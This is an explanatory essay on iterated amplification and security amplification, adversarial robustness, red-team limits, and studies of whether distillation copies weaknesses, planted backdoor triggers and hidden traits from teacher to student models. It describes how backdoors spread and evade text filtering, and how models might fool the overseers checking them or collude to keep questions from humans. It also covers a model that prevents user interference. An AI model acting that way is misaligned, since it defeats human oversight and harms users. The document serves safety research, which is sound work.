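Saunders contrasts this with a *high-bandwidth overseer*, a person who spends between fifteen minutes and a day on a problem and reads as much as time allows. The high-bandwidth version is easier to picture and makes better use of human judgement, but one corrupted copy could pass long, persuasive messages to the rest. Saunders concluded that Christiano's hopes depended mainly on the low-bandwidth version, and so became more nervous about the whole approach. The low-bandwidth version would require people to work out how to reason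 in tiny explicit steps, which the model would then learn from them. Another researcher doubted that such a restricted overseer could compete with ordinary AI systems.

Commenters on Saunders's post discussed a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system runs briefly to design the rules for a low-bandwidth one. A group of 10¹⁵ copies might finish that job safely even if a group of 10²⁰ would probably run into an attack. One commenter warned that if an attack did corrupt the first system, that system could hide the attack in the rules, and the people who checked them might fall for it too.

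### Skills that do not split

Some abilities depend on seeing a whole problem. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and persistent critic of the method, gives the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from many sentences and can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing what comes to mind. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the group can't use the skill.

Christiano accepts the loss and proposes "to go on breaking tasks down anyway". Translation gets worse with each round of splitting, until the overseer may know no French at all and can only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He hopes that enough copies could still reach any level of ability by reasoning, and relearn French from books and experts. He concedes that this doesn't remove the security problem, because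 outside material can also contain attacks, but it might separate that problem from training the model.

Christiano played three rounds of a game to see how far splitting could go. In the game, two debaters argued about what an image showed. A debater might say the picture showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that claim about the ears with claims about lines and angles. If they still disagreed, the judge could look at a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested that a group could identify the image by building up from the pixels. Wei Dai replied that this works only for differences people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

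Wei Dai extended the objection from translation to helpfulness. Working out what somebody means, and what they would object to, may also depend on knowledge that people can't express in small pieces. An overseer without that knowledge would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without noticing. It would also be easier to trick with double meanings, so the problem affects security as well as usefulness. In the simple count, splitting would then reduce s but raise a, the number of weaknesses that amplification adds.

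Christiano answered that the starting overseer has to avoid working against people but doesn't have to understand them well, and that its understanding can improve as the group grows. If an assistant was asked to make money and broke into a bank without realising that its user would object, he would call this a failure of competence that is fairly easy to avoid. Wei Dai acknowledged reading more into Christiano's aim than Christiano had intended, but still asked whether an overseer that started with so little understanding could learn enough to be useful.

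Even a skill that can be split into subtasks may be harder to learn that way. Christiano suggested that a group could translate by working out what the parts of a sentence mean, combining those meanings, and expressing the result in the other language. Wei Dai observed that machines had learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, without learning to apply linguistics in this way. Each round ends with a model learning the subtasks, so a subtask that is harder to learn than the original task can stall the process. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on the method. Developers who want a competitive model will therefore be tempted to let each copy see more, which exposes it to more attacks.

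### Mistakes in the splitting procedure

Meta-execution resembles programming, as Wei Dai noted, because somebody has to decide how to divide each task and can get it wrong. A bug in the procedure can create a weakness that no single copy had, and replacing the copies won't fix it.

Christiano gives an example in which every step looks innocent. To decide what the group should do for a user, one copy works out what the user wants and another works out which behaviour is best according to those wants. The second copy then has an imperfect description of the user's values and an instruction to pursue it as far as possible. If the user might interfere, the best plan by that description could include preventing the interference. Christiano recommends asking what the group should do *given that* the description is only its best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. The procedure's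 designer has to know to phrase the question this way, and Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know exactly what rules the overseer should follow.

Repairing a flaw after finding it would also be hard. When a large group produces a bad answer, the mistake may have entered at any of very many points, and each copy that checks can see only a small part of the record. Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and working backwards, asking at each point which reply would have needed to be different. Wei Dai doubted that this could work when any of several changes would have prevented the mistake. Christiano didn't expect to rely on this method. He would instead add the failure to a store of experience that the group consults in later decisions.

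The broader dispute is over whether well-behaved copies make a well-behaved group. Critics often point to harmful companies staffed by decent people. One defender of amplification replied that people in companies compete for money and power, while copies of one conscientious person would share the same goals and watch for signs of trouble. This reply is reasonable if each copy understands what it is working on. Another critic considered the extreme case in which each copy does only the work of a single logic gate. The copies' good intentions then make no difference, because the group's behaviour depends on how the gates are connected. This is close to Langlois's objection that an input might act as a program running on a group of harmless copies.

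Smaller pieces therefore protect each copy from harmful inputs but make it less able to notice what the group is doing. Christiano listed two ways a group could go wrong even though its members behave well: patterns that spread easily from copy to copy might take over, and harmless steps might add up to a harmful search, as in the example about the user's wants. He thought security and reliability amplification, applied to whole groups, could probably deal with the first. The second would require a better theory of which searches are dangerous.

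### What became of the idea

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He gave no reason there. The most likely one is that some human abilities can't be broken into pieces. He concedes this in a later essay and asks whether the remaining abilities are enough. If that is the reason, the group would need another way to recover the lost abilities, such as learning from outside sources, and that would need its own protection against attacks.

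Christiano had proposed two simple experiments with people in the role of the copies. One would test whether they could judge arguments in the abstract at least as well as by reading them directly. The other would test whether a group could reach decisions without any member encountering a chosen simple idea, even when someone designed the inputs to expose them to it. He had spent part of a summer on dwimmer, a programming project that used meta-execution. The project did not measure how much harder an attack became, but it left him more optimistic about these claims, though unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming.

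Few people have taken the idea further. One commenter on the original proposal searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", found only one passing mention in three years, and asked whether researchers had decided that the problem was unimportant or too hard. The only person to reply said the approach sounded to them like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

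In later theoretical work, Christiano tried to define when a group that answers questions knows at least as much as any simpler process it is supposed to judge. He called this property *ascription universality*. Another researcher complained that almost nobody discussed this idea either, although some prominent colleagues considered it among the most exciting of recent years. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on many samples. For a simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. An average gives little information about the worst input, so this result doesn't settle how far s can fall.

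### Weaknesses that the method leaves in place

Christiano says in his proposal that security amplification, even if it worked as he hopes, would remove only the weaknesses that came from the original human overseer. The learning process can introduce new weaknesses in each generation, and a model may be unable to represent or learn fully secure behavior, however good its teacher. He left both problems to other methods. Distillation also depends on what he calls *informed oversight*, meaning that the overseer understands enough of what the new model is doing to judge it, and security amplification can't replace that.

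## The case that copying keeps adding new weaknesses

Security amplification is applied to the overseer, but people use the model trained to copy the overseer. Any weaknesses that the last round of training adds (the n in the simple count) therefore reach users, however well amplification works.

Christiano accepts this limit. He hopes only that security amplification can make a model as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it. The dispute is over how secure that algorithm is and whether developers can make it more secure.

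### Why a good copy can still fail

Training adjusts a network until its answers match the overseer's on a sample of inputs, but doesn't check inputs outside the sample. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but a training set of a billion questions still covers a tiny part of what someone could type. Many networks would agree on those billion questions and disagree elsewhere, and training settles on one of them. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that perfect imitation would require infinite data, model size and training time.

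Networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble their training examples. Developers measure this by testing a model on examples they kept out of training, but DeepMind (2019) pointed out that such a test shows average performance, not the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to people but that a model treats radically differently, and traces them to the mathematical property that makes networks trainable, which is that the effects of small changes can be calculated. Attackers can use this property to search for failures as easily as developers use it to train the network. In one well-known case, an image classifier that was 88% confident that a photo showed a tabby cat became 99% confident that an almost identical photo showed guacamole.

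*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR AI, 2024) reports experiments that come close to isolating this effect. The researchers trained language models on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. Adding a few meaningless characters to a review often changed the model's answer, even though the right answer stayed the same. Because the training labels were correct, the models can't have picked up this weakness from them.

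Changing the random starting point, or using a slightly earlier saved version of the same model, also affected how easily an attack succeeded, sometimes more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than making it ten times larger. The researchers suspect that training can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary inputs, but that only some of these models resist attack. If so, a distilled model could match its overseer on every ordinary test and still be much easier to attack. The experiments don't show whether each training run creates different weaknesses or only a different number of them.

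### Yudkowsky's squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this one of his main objections to Christiano's method in a comment on the FAQ. He argued that training for a behaviour produces something that mostly conforms to it but "has a bunch of weird squiggles", meaning departures from the intended behaviour on inputs that look typical of the training data. He doesn't expect developers to be able to remove them with any realistic amount of extra computing power.

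Yudkowsky thinks a powerful system will also run into its own squiggles. Any plan that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random plan, so a system that searches for such plans keeps producing unusual inputs for itself. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, has no aims of its own, but Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't guarantee a neutral model. When a model helps to train its successor, its squiggles can affect what the successor learns. In the simple count, new weaknesses in one generation could then raise n in the next.

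Christiano replied that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. He said a model may do badly on unfamiliar inputs, but developers can train it on those inputs and repeat this as the inputs change. He thought the evidence fitted a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse a model does over a long series of inputs than the best model it could have learned to be. On adversarial examples, he guessed that getting every variation of an image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

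A limit on total mistakes offers little protection if one mistake can be disastrous. Christiano acknowledged that a model could do arbitrarily badly after deployment until developers corrected it, and the correction would usually come too late to prevent a catastrophic failure. In the transit example, the city would learn about the contractor's trick only after signing the contract.

Christiano therefore hoped only for something narrower, that the model will avoid irreversible actions. Another commenter doubted that developers could separate this requirement from the rest of the task. In a task as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly every decision. Splitting the task into small decisions doesn't help if many of them go wrong together.

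### Training for the worst case

The proposed remedy is to train every distilled model so that even its worst behaviour is tolerable. Christiano thinks the difficulty of doing this is one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible. The loop helps here because the amplified overseer should be smarter than the model it trains, and so better at recognising a catastrophic output. In a 2018 essay, Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to find a model that never produces catastrophic outputs.

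In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model to handle them. The search always misses some failures. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of searching would then reach the 16th failure, a year the 24th, and a thousand years only the 34th. The model will face far more situations in the world than its developers can give it, so it will eventually fail in some of the ways they missed.

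Verification means proving that no input makes the model misbehave. This is hard for large networks, and it requires a precise definition of misbehaviour. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer to define it. A proof would show that the fast new model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. Developers could then use the new model to build a trusted model of the next overseer and repeat the process, extending the guarantee to each generation. They would still need a secure starting point, perhaps a weak model that answers a narrow range of questions.

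One commenter objected that most verification methods assume that checking an output against the definition is fast and takes almost no resources. Here, each check would require consulting a resource-intensive overseer, and a proof might need far more checks than training does. Christiano answered that running the definition would take only somewhat more computation than running the model. If avoiding catastrophe is easy compared with the task itself, proving that the model avoids it might not add much computation.

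Transparency means examining how a model works inside. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Tests would show that the humans always do as they're told, but looking inside their heads might reveal that they obey only because they expect to die otherwise. He argues that the worst failures require a model to use its intelligence for something harmful. Training develops intelligence only in the parts of a model that are active on the training data, so inspectors could look for warning signs there.

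This argument works better for deliberate sabotage than for simple errors. A network doesn't need intelligence to mistake a cat for guacamole, so that kind of error may not show in its behaviour on ordinary data. Christiano also warns against repeatedly training away whatever inspectors find, since this could remove only the flaws that people understand. If people are unsure of their methods and find a potentially catastrophic flaw, they should treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

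### Inputs that testers can't produce

A model might misbehave only on an input that testers can't create. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. Testers can't supply those factors during training, but somebody may publish them later. A simpler trigger would be a date after the end of training.

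Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe such a situation instead of producing it. Hubinger calls the description a *pseudo-input*. The adversary might propose "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer would examine the model's inner workings to judge how the model would respond. Christiano would restrict the descriptions to ones that a good model can pass. He would not allow "any input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails it by definition.

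Hubinger suggests allowing any description and weighting it by how likely the situation is. The penalty is roughly

P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given the situation).

If one proposal in a hundred contains the words "independently audited" and the model fails on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.9%. Impossible situations get no weight, so nobody has to exclude them by hand.

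This weighting works better for accidents than for attacks. If a dangerous phrase almost never appears in honest proposals, it receives a penalty close to zero, but a contractor who knows the phrase will use it every time. The overseer would have to predict what attackers will discover as well as what ordinary users will ask.

The overseer also consults copies of the model it is checking, so a flaw in the model could affect the check. Hubinger proposes giving the job to an older version that developers already trust. If a problem appears, they can find where it began by repeatedly testing the saved version halfway through the stretch of training that contains the change. With a thousand saved versions, this would take about ten checks, and training could restart from just before the problem began. The proposal works only if the older version can still recognise misbehaviour in the newer one.

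Developers could run these checks at intervals or make the overseer's verdict part of the training signal. Hubinger sees one advantage in continuous checking, which is that it could steer a model away from deception before it learns to deceive. But the model may learn to satisfy the checker without becoming safe. That would be an introduced vulnerability that the developers' own detector would miss. Hubinger thinks the danger may be greater when developers train the model for the overseer's approval, because it then has a direct incentive to fool the overseer.

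### An adversary that chooses what to check

In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger also proposed putting an adversary inside the amplification step of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The procedure splits a question into two subquestions, and the adversary predicts how well the model would answer each. The procedure then usually expands the subquestion with the worse predicted answer and lets the model answer the other directly. Some randomness in the choice keeps the adversary from always exploring the same places.

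The main purpose is to save human effort by having people answer only the questions where their help is most useful. The adversary could also help inspectors trace a mistake. A full record of how the group reached an answer may contain a million final steps. If the record branches in two at each level, a perfect adversary could follow the faulty branch to its end in about twenty choices.

Hubinger says this method is not a plan for building an aligned general AI. If the model or the adversary became much more capable than the other, the checks might fail. If both had aims of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from reaching a human. A trigger like the factors of RSA-2048 could also escape notice. The method mostly examines questions that arise in normal work, so it would miss a weakness that only an attacker would trigger unless a separate adversary supplied the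 right question.

### Attackers abler than the red team

A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system so its developers can fix it. In a discussion of AI control and computer security, Wei Dai asked Christiano how a red team could protect a system from an attacker more capable than the team.

Christiano said he would be satisfied with protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI the available computing power could produce. A sufficiently powerful attacker can always physically break in, but ordinary security flaws are worse because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

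Wei Dai didn't see how this made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its flaws before an attacker does. A proof would require defining "no smarter than the best AI" mathematically, which seemed very hard. The second approach would require defenders to find every flaw the attacker could, and even a slightly smarter attacker might find others.

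Christiano thought adversarial training was the only realistic option. Wei Dai answered that the kinds of flaw a red team finds depend on its abilities, and that an AI built with the same computing power but different abilities might find more. The red team would also learn from a human judge what counts as a catastrophe, and both the judge and the red team would fail to recognise some catastrophes.

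Christiano didn't claim to have a solution. He pointed to security amplification, which leaves out the weaknesses that matter most on this view.

In the discussion under the FAQ, Christiano gave a more specific reason why an imperfect tester could still be useful. Suppose the amplified overseer's task is to look for an input on which the new model would behave catastrophically, and that it fails at this task 10% of the time. The 10% is the share of searches that fail, not the share of inputs on which the new model misbehaves, and developers can search again. If the failures are independent, three searches will all miss the problem only once in a thousand times.

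One commenter pointed out that an overseer could be good at testing models on average and still miss the flaw in the one model being trained. Christiano replied that the overseer would spend perhaps half its time testing that model, so missing the flaw every time would badly hurt its average performance. This assumes that the overseer is able to find the flaw and that its misses would count as failures in training. If the overseer has a blind spot, every search could miss the same flaw, and nobody may find out.

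### Results with language models

Early experiments on language models gave modest results. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a model continue pieces of fan fiction and tried to keep it from introducing new injuries. They filtered the continuations with a second model, trained partly on examples written by people trying to fool it. The filter could be very strict without making the stories noticeably worse.

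Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The filter got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but it probably made little progress against some others. Adversarial training also didn't improve its reliability on ordinary text. Wei Dai's argument predicts this pattern, although the evidence comes from one small project.

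FAR AI's 2024 experiments gave more encouraging results about model size. Without adversarial training, larger models were only slightly harder to attack, and the trend was erratic. During adversarial training, larger models improved faster than smaller ones and became more secure. On film reviews, after ten rounds of training, a stronger version of the training attack still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Larger models trained against a weak attack also gained some resistance to a stronger attack of a different kind, but smaller models did not.

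These results support Christiano's guess that network size matters, but size helped little until the models were trained on attacks. A 20% attack success rate is far too high for a system that must never fail catastrophically, since an attacker can keep trying. The largest model that FAR AI trained in this way had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than today's leading models have. The tasks also had clear right answers, unlike most questions people would ask an amplified overseer.

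More recent work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. People can still get past the safeguards on openly downloadable models through adversarial prompts or further training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes worst-case prompts among the ways a model that did well in training can become unsafe.

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers have been studied for longer. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that about 9,000 papers over ten years produced very limited progress. Scores on a standard test rose steadily until around 2020 and then levelled off. One defence published at a leading security conference was 92% accurate on ordinary images, but Carlini attacked it and cut its accuracy to 5% with almost no effort.

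Carlini thinks text may be easier to defend because it offers an attacker fewer possible changes. But he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works, and he doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. He advises safety researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Christiano's focus on catastrophic failures may meet that condition, though protecting a distilled model from every input that would make it give a city bad advice probably doesn't.

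### Consequences for inheritance and filtering

If most weaknesses are new in each generation, inheritance matters less. An attack that worked on one model would often fail on the next, so the attacker would have to search for a new one. But the developers' list of known flaws would go out of date just as quickly.

Filtering would have to start again in every generation. A filter like meta-execution, which works without anyone knowing which phrase is dangerous, is better suited to this than a list of repairs. But Christiano's plan also relies on gains that multiply from round to round, and distillation could cancel them. Suppose amplification doubles the time needed to find an attack, but training always leaves some weakness that takes only an hour to find. Finding an attack would take two hours against the overseer, one hour against the new model, and two hours against the next overseer,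 so twenty rounds would achieve no more than one round. To make progress, developers would have to improve the training.

New weaknesses may also look inherited. If the same training method favours long proposals, each generation will learn to approve them even if its overseer never did. Finding the same flaw in a model and its successor therefore doesn't prove that the successor inherited it. Researchers would also have to train a comparison model on answers from a source without the flaw and check whether that model develops it too.

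## Whether copying a model copies its exploitable inputs

Weaknesses accumulate only if c, the share of the overseer's weaknesses that distillation copies into the new model, is close to 1. Researchers have measured something like c for single copying steps, mostly with image classifiers and language models. They call the copied model the *teacher* and the new one the *student*. The share of weaknesses copied ranges from almost none to almost all, depending mostly on what the student was trained on and which network it started from.

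### Why a teacher and its student may fail together

Suppose the words "independently audited" fool both an overseer and the model trained to copy it. The copy may have learned this weakness from training questions that contained the phrase and came with the overseer's wrong verdicts. Researchers can test this by removing those questions, or varying their number, and checking whether the copy's weakness changes accordingly.

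The overseer's helpers and the new model may also share a starting network, since developers usually take a network pretrained on a large body of text and train it further. Both could inherit a flaw from that network rather than through the overseer's answers. To check for this, researchers can start the new model from a different network or from random weights.

The teacher and student may instead have learned the same misleading feature from similar data. If most of the audited proposals in the city's records were sound, any model trained on those records might come to trust the phrase. The most important control is therefore an equal model trained on the same data without the teacher. Only failures that the student has and this control lacks are evidence of copying. A student trained by a teacher without the flaw is a useful second comparison.

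### Image classifiers

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, came close to measuring c directly. They altered 5,000 test photographs to fool a teacher network, which worked about 85% of the time. They tested the successful images on smaller students distilled from the teacher and on a network of the same design trained without it. The images fooled the independent network 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

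Nearly half of the attacks also worked on a network that had no contact with the teacher. Someone who tested only the distilled students might have estimated c at about 0.5. If copying never removes a weakness that the student would have had anyway, copying made the students vulnerable to only 7% to 14% of the attacks that the independent network resisted.

Those extra failures seem to come from the teacher. With another pair of networks, Ojha and colleagues built the attack against an unrelated network instead of the teacher, and it fooled the independent and distilled students about equally often. Copying also depended on the teacher and student having similar designs. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, an older design, the distilled students were no easier to fool than the independent one.

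Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared each student with two controls that started from the same weights, one trained without a teacher and one trained with a teacher that gave every answer equal probability. Students often resembled their real teachers only slightly more than the controls did. When the resemblance was substantial, it was usually stronger on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers.

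The students also trained on the true labels, so they could learn the right answers without the teacher, but they could learn its particular mistakes only from the teacher itself. In a further test, the researchers planted a specific error in a small text model, and distillation copied it reliably. These errors occurred on ordinary inputs, though, and attackers usually use very unusual ones.

*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) credits Papernot and colleagues with finding that distillation could make networks more resistant to small changes in an image. Carlini and Wagner defeated this approach, known as defensive distillation, with stronger attacks in 2017. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) cites their work as evidence that student models are not robust when their teachers were trained in the ordinary way.

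The same paper reports that students of adversarially trained teachers inherit some resistance, and that including attacked images in distillation gives them more. *DARD* (2025) describes this as the field's general approach, in which the student learns the teacher's behaviour on both clean and attacked examples. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that the resistance can disappear without a change of this kind, and gives a training objective that preserves it.

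### Robot policies that never copied each other

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies, programs that turn camera images into movements. It compares five algorithms that learn by imitating human demonstrations, using three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. The attack added the same faint pattern to every camera image.

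On the can task, a pattern built against one policy often made others fail too. The pattern built against a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, cut a plain imitation policy's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise of the same strength. It also cut the success rate of a policy with a memory of earlier images to 11%, compared with 83% under random noise, and that of a transformer policy to 50%, compared with 93%.

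Attacks transferred much less on the easier lifting task, where patterns made for other algorithms barely affected four of the five policies. The fifth, which has a memory, fell from 95% success to 11% in the worst case. But random noise alone cut its success to 41%, so much of that drop is weak evidence of transfer.

None of these policies had learned from another. They used the same type of image-processing network and learned from human demonstrations of the same tasks. Kalra and colleagues don't settle whether the shared weaknesses came from visual features, network design, the training objective or the tasks. The policies almost certainly didn't inherit these weaknesses from the demonstrators, since a faint pattern on a camera image wouldn't make a person drop a can.

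These would be introduced weaknesses that only look inherited, like the preference for long proposals. Attacks were generally strongest between separately trained policies that used the same algorithm. A loop that repeats one training method in every generation creates much the same conditions.

### Planted triggers

A *backdoor* is a weakness that someone plants by training a model to behave normally unless a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, appears. Backdoors are useful for measuring inheritance because a model that didn't inherit the backdoor is very unlikely to respond to its trigger. But they may be a poor guide to natural weaknesses, because whoever plants a backdoor chooses how strong and specific it is.

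De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, took six existing backdoors that made a language model answer harmful requests and distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean student, using a popular set of ordinary instructions. Every student answered fewer than 6% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Most of the teachers' backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time, so there was little to pass on. The clearest case is a teacher whose trigger worked 93% of the time and whose student responded to it only 2% of the time.

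The triggers used words that hardly ever occur in ordinary instructions, so the students had almost no chance to learn about them. De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from three words that are each common but rarely appear together. Some students responded to these triggers up to about 60% of the time. The backdoor passed to students more strongly when more training examples contained at least one of the three words.

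Some of those high figures overstate the trigger's effect. One student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45% without it, so most of the 63% reflects a weaker general tendency to refuse. A harmless version of the test, in which the trigger made the model answer in French, gave clearer results. It showed that a backdoor can pass between model families, because a student from a different company's family answered in French 69% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it.

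Transfer also depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student trains on. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then choosing one. A student can train on the finished text alone, or it can learn to match the probabilities, which contain much more information. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers that refused every request containing a trigger. None of the students trained on examples of the triggered refusal.

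Students trained on the teacher's finished text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than untouched models did (2.2%). Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities averaged 20%, and the highest reached 85.5%. A common word from the trigger probably makes the teacher slightly more likely to refuse without changing what it writes, so the effect doesn't show up in the text alone.

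Testers can miss an inherited backdoor if they look for it in its original form. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The students that inherited the behaviour refused in different words, so a search for that sentence found no matches in the students' answers.

Backdoors pass from teacher to student much more easily when the full trigger appears in the training questions. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put the trigger in 2% of the questions. They mainly studied *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next piece of text. The student gave harmful answers to 89% of triggered requests, compared with 53% to 62% for three older methods. With the trigger in only 0.5% of the questions, the rate was still between 32% and 72% across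 four pairs of models.

Fu and colleagues also removed every harmful answer the student wrote before the teacher could score it, but the backdoor still passed to the student. When they averaged the teacher's probabilities for matched questions with and without the trigger, the student responded almost identically to both. This suggests that the backdoor passes through the difference between these probabilities. Checking the training text for harmful answers therefore isn't enough to rule out a backdoor.

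| Experiment | Trigger in the training questions | What the student learned from | Student's response to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, ordinary triggers | Almost never | Probabilities | 1–6% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, common-word trigger, ordinary questions | Separate words | Finished text | 0–3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, common-word trigger, ordinary questions | Separate words | Probabilities | 19–86% |
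| Fu and colleagues | In 2% of questions | Finished text | 57% |
| Fu and colleagues | In 2% of questions | Probabilities, on the student's own answers | 89% |

The models and behaviours differ between rows, so the table supports only rough comparisons. Still, training on finished text transferred almost none of the behaviour when the full trigger was missing and more than half when it was present.

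The amount of training also matters. In Luo, Qi and colleagues' *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), ten triggered questions added to a thousand clean ones had almost no effect after eight passes through the data. After sixteen passes, the student gave harmful answers to 67% of triggered requests. Its answers to harmful requests without the trigger became safer than before distillation, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting the size of the teacher's corrections delayed the backdoor but did not reliably prevent it.

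*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a similar slow start with image triggers. When there were too few triggered examples, the student never learned the backdoor. When a student did learn it, the behaviour began to appear in its own answers, and the teacher's feedback on those answers strengthened it.

A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added doctored images to the distillation data that a clean teacher already classified as the attacker wanted. The student learned the trigger without any change to the teacher. Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive copying. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reported this for triggers tuned in advance against a stand-in for the student.

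In Christiano's method, the amplified overseer normally produces a finished answer. A group of copies has no obvious single set of probabilities for the new model to match, which should protect the new model from some of these effects. That protection would be weaker if the dishonest contractor managed to insert the phrase "independently audited" into enough of the training questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

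A student model can pick up some of its teacher's properties from training data that contains no relevant examples. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared in several of OpenAI's models and in one openly available model.

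Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student in the direction the teacher has already moved. The researchers found no transfer between models that started with different weights, which seemed to confirm that the shared start was necessary.

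Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models to prefer an animal, had them produce numbers, and compared students trained on those numbers with control students of an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same network, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control, and the probability they gave to its name typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

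The teacher and student don't need to start from the same network for the preference to pass between them, but a shared start makes a very large difference when the student sees only finished text. It mattered much less when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. With that method, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs from the same network had no consistent advantage.

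The effect has limits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher whose preference came from a written instruction passed it on clearly in only one of four models. A more complicated attitude, that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer at all. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training the whole network.

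A general preference for one supplier could be an exploitable input if that supplier knew about it, but a fondness for cats is not. Mansurov and colleagues give a plausible reason why preferences pass to a distilled model more easily than backdoor triggers. A broad property slightly changes the teacher's output on almost every input, while a backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears.

Their own experiment supports this. Besides the backdoored teachers, they had teachers trained on a set of school science questions. A small student that learned only from such a teacher's number sequences scored 56% on a similar test. A student of a teacher without that training scored 47%, and the untouched model 50%. The same kind of number sequences passed on essentially none of the backdoor. (Most results come from one training run, so small differences may be chance.)

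### Weaknesses already in the starting network

A model can have abilities that it doesn't show. *Unlearning* trains a model to suppress an unwanted ability, but a little further training often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hidden ability passes to a student.

Researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a clean model on English only. They then trained two students to match the clean model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the clean model almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the second learned it about as slowly as the clean model, but the first learned it quickly because its Korean ability had survived the earlier training.

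The researchers then copied models whose Korean they had suppressed by ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random numbers were again much slower to relearn it. They could also partly scramble the starting network. More scrambling generally removed more of the hidden ability, but restoring the useful abilities then took more computing. At the strongest setting, the result matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing.

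These tests attacked the student by training it further, and an attacker who can only enter prompts may not be able to revive such an ability. But they do show that a student can keep an ability from its starting network that its teacher never displays. If developers build every generation from the same pretrained network, improving the teacher won't necessarily remove a flaw in that network.

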